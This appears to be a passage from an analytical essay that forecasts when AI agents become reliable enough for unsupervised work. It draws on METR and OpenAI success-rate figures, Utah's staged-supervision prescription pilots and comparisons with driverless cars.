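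The gap is largest on tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review on the November update. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer cannot mark such work the way it can mark programs and proofs.

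### What OpenAI's researchers get from agents

Some of the best evidence on reliability in real work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, which estimates how often AI agents complete the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which count a task as a success only if no person had to step in. The lower half of the table is a rough calculation from the upper half. It assumes, as METR's curve does, that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time a task doubles in length.

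| Research tasks at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On these figures, agents became much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but hardly any better at reliably finishing short ones. The 80 per cent estimates are shaky because they extend the curve well beyond the lengths the two figures cover. But the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reached a similar result from OpenAI's data. His ratios imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while estimates based on standard AI tests, or benchmarks, would give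 the same models six or seven hours.

METR's famous charts seem to measure something different from OpenAI's figures, rather than being wrong, as Naam concluded. METR writes its tasks to be clear, self-contained and possible, whereas a researcher may give an agent a vague request or one that nobody could fulfil. If 15 per cent of researchers' requests were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement. But companies that buy agents will give them vague requests too, so OpenAI's figures are a better guide to product readiness than METR's.

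The kind of task mattered even more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users, so an average over all research tasks would describe neither task well. Monitoring is repetitive, and problems usually show up in the run's metrics. Code that serves users has to be fast and correct on thousands of machines, and a flaw may appear only under heavy use.

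People still make up for much of the agents' unreliability. Fortune (2026), citing an earlier OpenAI update from September, reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. An agent that asks for help twice in a day's work can be a very good product for an expert who knows how to answer, but a much worse one for a customer who doesn't.

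Price also separates OpenAI's researchers from ordinary customers. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest use at up to $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and few other employers would spend that much per person.

### Loosening the checks in stages

A company can release a system before it is reliable enough to work alone. Karpathy told Patel that he expected an "autonomy slider" in call centres, with AI handling perhaps 80 per cent of the work and passing the rest to people, and one person supervising about five AIs. This way, the company can earn money from the product and learn how it fails while people are still there to catch its mistakes.

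In October 2026, Utah began a formal version of this in medicine by approving a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, without a doctor's visit, from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

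If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, they can rule out an error rate above about 3 per cent. After 500, they can rule out one above about 0.6 per cent. They would probably still miss a harm that affects one patient in 10,000, because the chance of even one case among 500 patients is about 5 per cent. This seems acceptable for acne, since the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, but 500 reviews would be far too few for chemotherapy.

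Utah also widened the range of inputs gradually. Its earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covered only renewals. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that the system could renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician had already prescribed the drug, so a human had made the riskiest decision. Politico reported in January 2026 that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Nolla's system makes the initial decision to prescribe, but only for one mild condition.

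The legal arrangement is also temporary. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the office can adjust how a rule applies to a particular AI product, but only for a limited, supervised period and together with the agency that regulates the industry. The office learns from each pilot which rules to recommend changing. Under staged supervision, reviewers who have approved a hundred good decisions in a row may stop reading carefully, which would make the system look more reliable on record than it is.

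### A procedure for forecasting

Once the forecaster has named the use, six questions turn all this into a forecast.

1. Who chose the inputs? If the maker did, the demonstration shows capability and almost nothing about reliability, especially after many attempts.
2. What is the failure rate on the cases that people will bring? If nobody has published one, the forecast should be wide.
3. What does an error cost, and can anyone undo it? This sets the number of nines the use needs.
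4. Who checks the result, how quickly, and at what price? A cheap automatic check can replace several nines.
5. How fast are reliability and price improving? Two measurements of the same kind of work at different dates are worth more than any number of new demonstrations.
6. How long did comparable cases take? The best comparisons share the cost of errors and the way people check them, and not just the technology.

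GPT-6 Astra's week-long tasks are a good current example. One specific use that would matter to many companies is having an agent do ordinary software work that would take a person about a day, and get it right 95 per cent of the time without anyone stepping in.

This is much better evidence than a company's film because METR chose the inputs, but the inputs were tidy. OpenAI's figure of 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours is closer to the stated use. An error in an internal tool might cause an hour of irritation, while one in a payment system might do vastly more harm. Automated tests catch many mistakes with little effort, but a programmer who has to read every line may save little time, and METR's first trial with experienced developers showed how badly people can misjudge how much time they save.

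The odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 0.15 in March (13 to 87) to 0.54 in October (35 to 65), a 3.6-fold increase in seven months. A 95 per cent success rate means odds of 19, which is 35 times October's. At the same pace, reaching that rate would take about 19 months, until the middle of 2028. At half that pace it would take until early 2030, and at twice the pace until August 2027.

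This calculation is probably a little optimistic. Agents at OpenAI seem to have barely improved on the shortest tasks, and they are unlikely to be more reliable on a day's work than on 15 minutes' work. Other companies also have messier software and less practice with agents than OpenAI, and only 17 per cent of the organizations in Gartner's survey had deployed any. On the other hand, GitHub Copilot, the closest comparable case, came only two years after GPT-3. Driverless cars took 15 years to reach a limited service, but a software team can usually undo a bad change, unlike a crash.

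Together these suggest a 50 per cent chance that the stated use will be dependable by early 2029, and an 80 per cent chance that it will become dependable between late 2027 and 2032. Agents that write code for an engineer to approve are already a product, but those that change payment or medical software without human review will arrive later than early 2029, and probably some time after the models are reliable enough to do the work.

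If the odds of success keep multiplying at the same rate, OpenAI's success rate for tasks of four to eight hours should reach about 66 per cent by May 2027. A rate below 50 per cent then would be a reason to move the whole forecast range later, and one above 80 per cent a reason to move it earlier.

### Whether old delays are still a guide

Many people who follow AI closely would object to using cases from 1954 or 2005 at all, and they have good evidence. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50 per cent horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours. Within two months she considered the forecast much too conservative, and by November METR's figure was about a working week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress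 about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI itself causes perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. If AI shortens the work needed for each additional nine of reliability, progress that took Tesla's engineers years could take months.

Patel made a related argument in a conversation with Karpathy. Engineers spent much of the decade before driverless taxis teaching cars to recognize objects and cope with unfamiliar scenes, and general models now come with much of that ability. Adapting one to a new kind of office work might therefore be more like opening a robotaxi service in another city than like inventing the robotaxi. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought language models still had many gaps, but he accepted that software spreads far faster than anything physical. Evidence from the year since then mostly supports Patel on ability, but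 the performance of OpenAI's own agents seems to support Karpathy on reliability.

The usual reply is that the harm errors cause changes slowly, and so do institutions. A better model does not make a crash less deadly or a leaked medical record less harmful. Karpathy said driverless cars had to wait for the law, insurance and public acceptance, among other things, and asked what the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on a Waymo would be. Physicians in Utah have to see 500 patients before they move to weekly samples, however capable the model is.

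Rapid progress can even make reliability slower to establish. A long record of safe use is evidence about the version that was used, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If a hospital needs 3,000 cases to establish 99.9 per cent reliability, the maker may replace the model before the hospital has seen that many. The hospital can then keep the old version, trust that the new one is at least as safe, or start again.

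A regulator with a good way to measure failures can move quickly, though. Utah's legislature created its AI office in May 2024, and the state went from approving prescription renewals to approving first prescriptions in about nine months.

The objection is therefore strongest where a mistake does little harm or a machine can catch it, as with Lean and the Riemann proof. There, past delays are almost no guide to the next few years. In medicine and driving they are still a useful guide, because part of each delay came from collecting evidence on people and roads. The length of that part depends on the number of patients or miles required, and a more capable model shortens it only if it makes regulators willing to accept less evidence.
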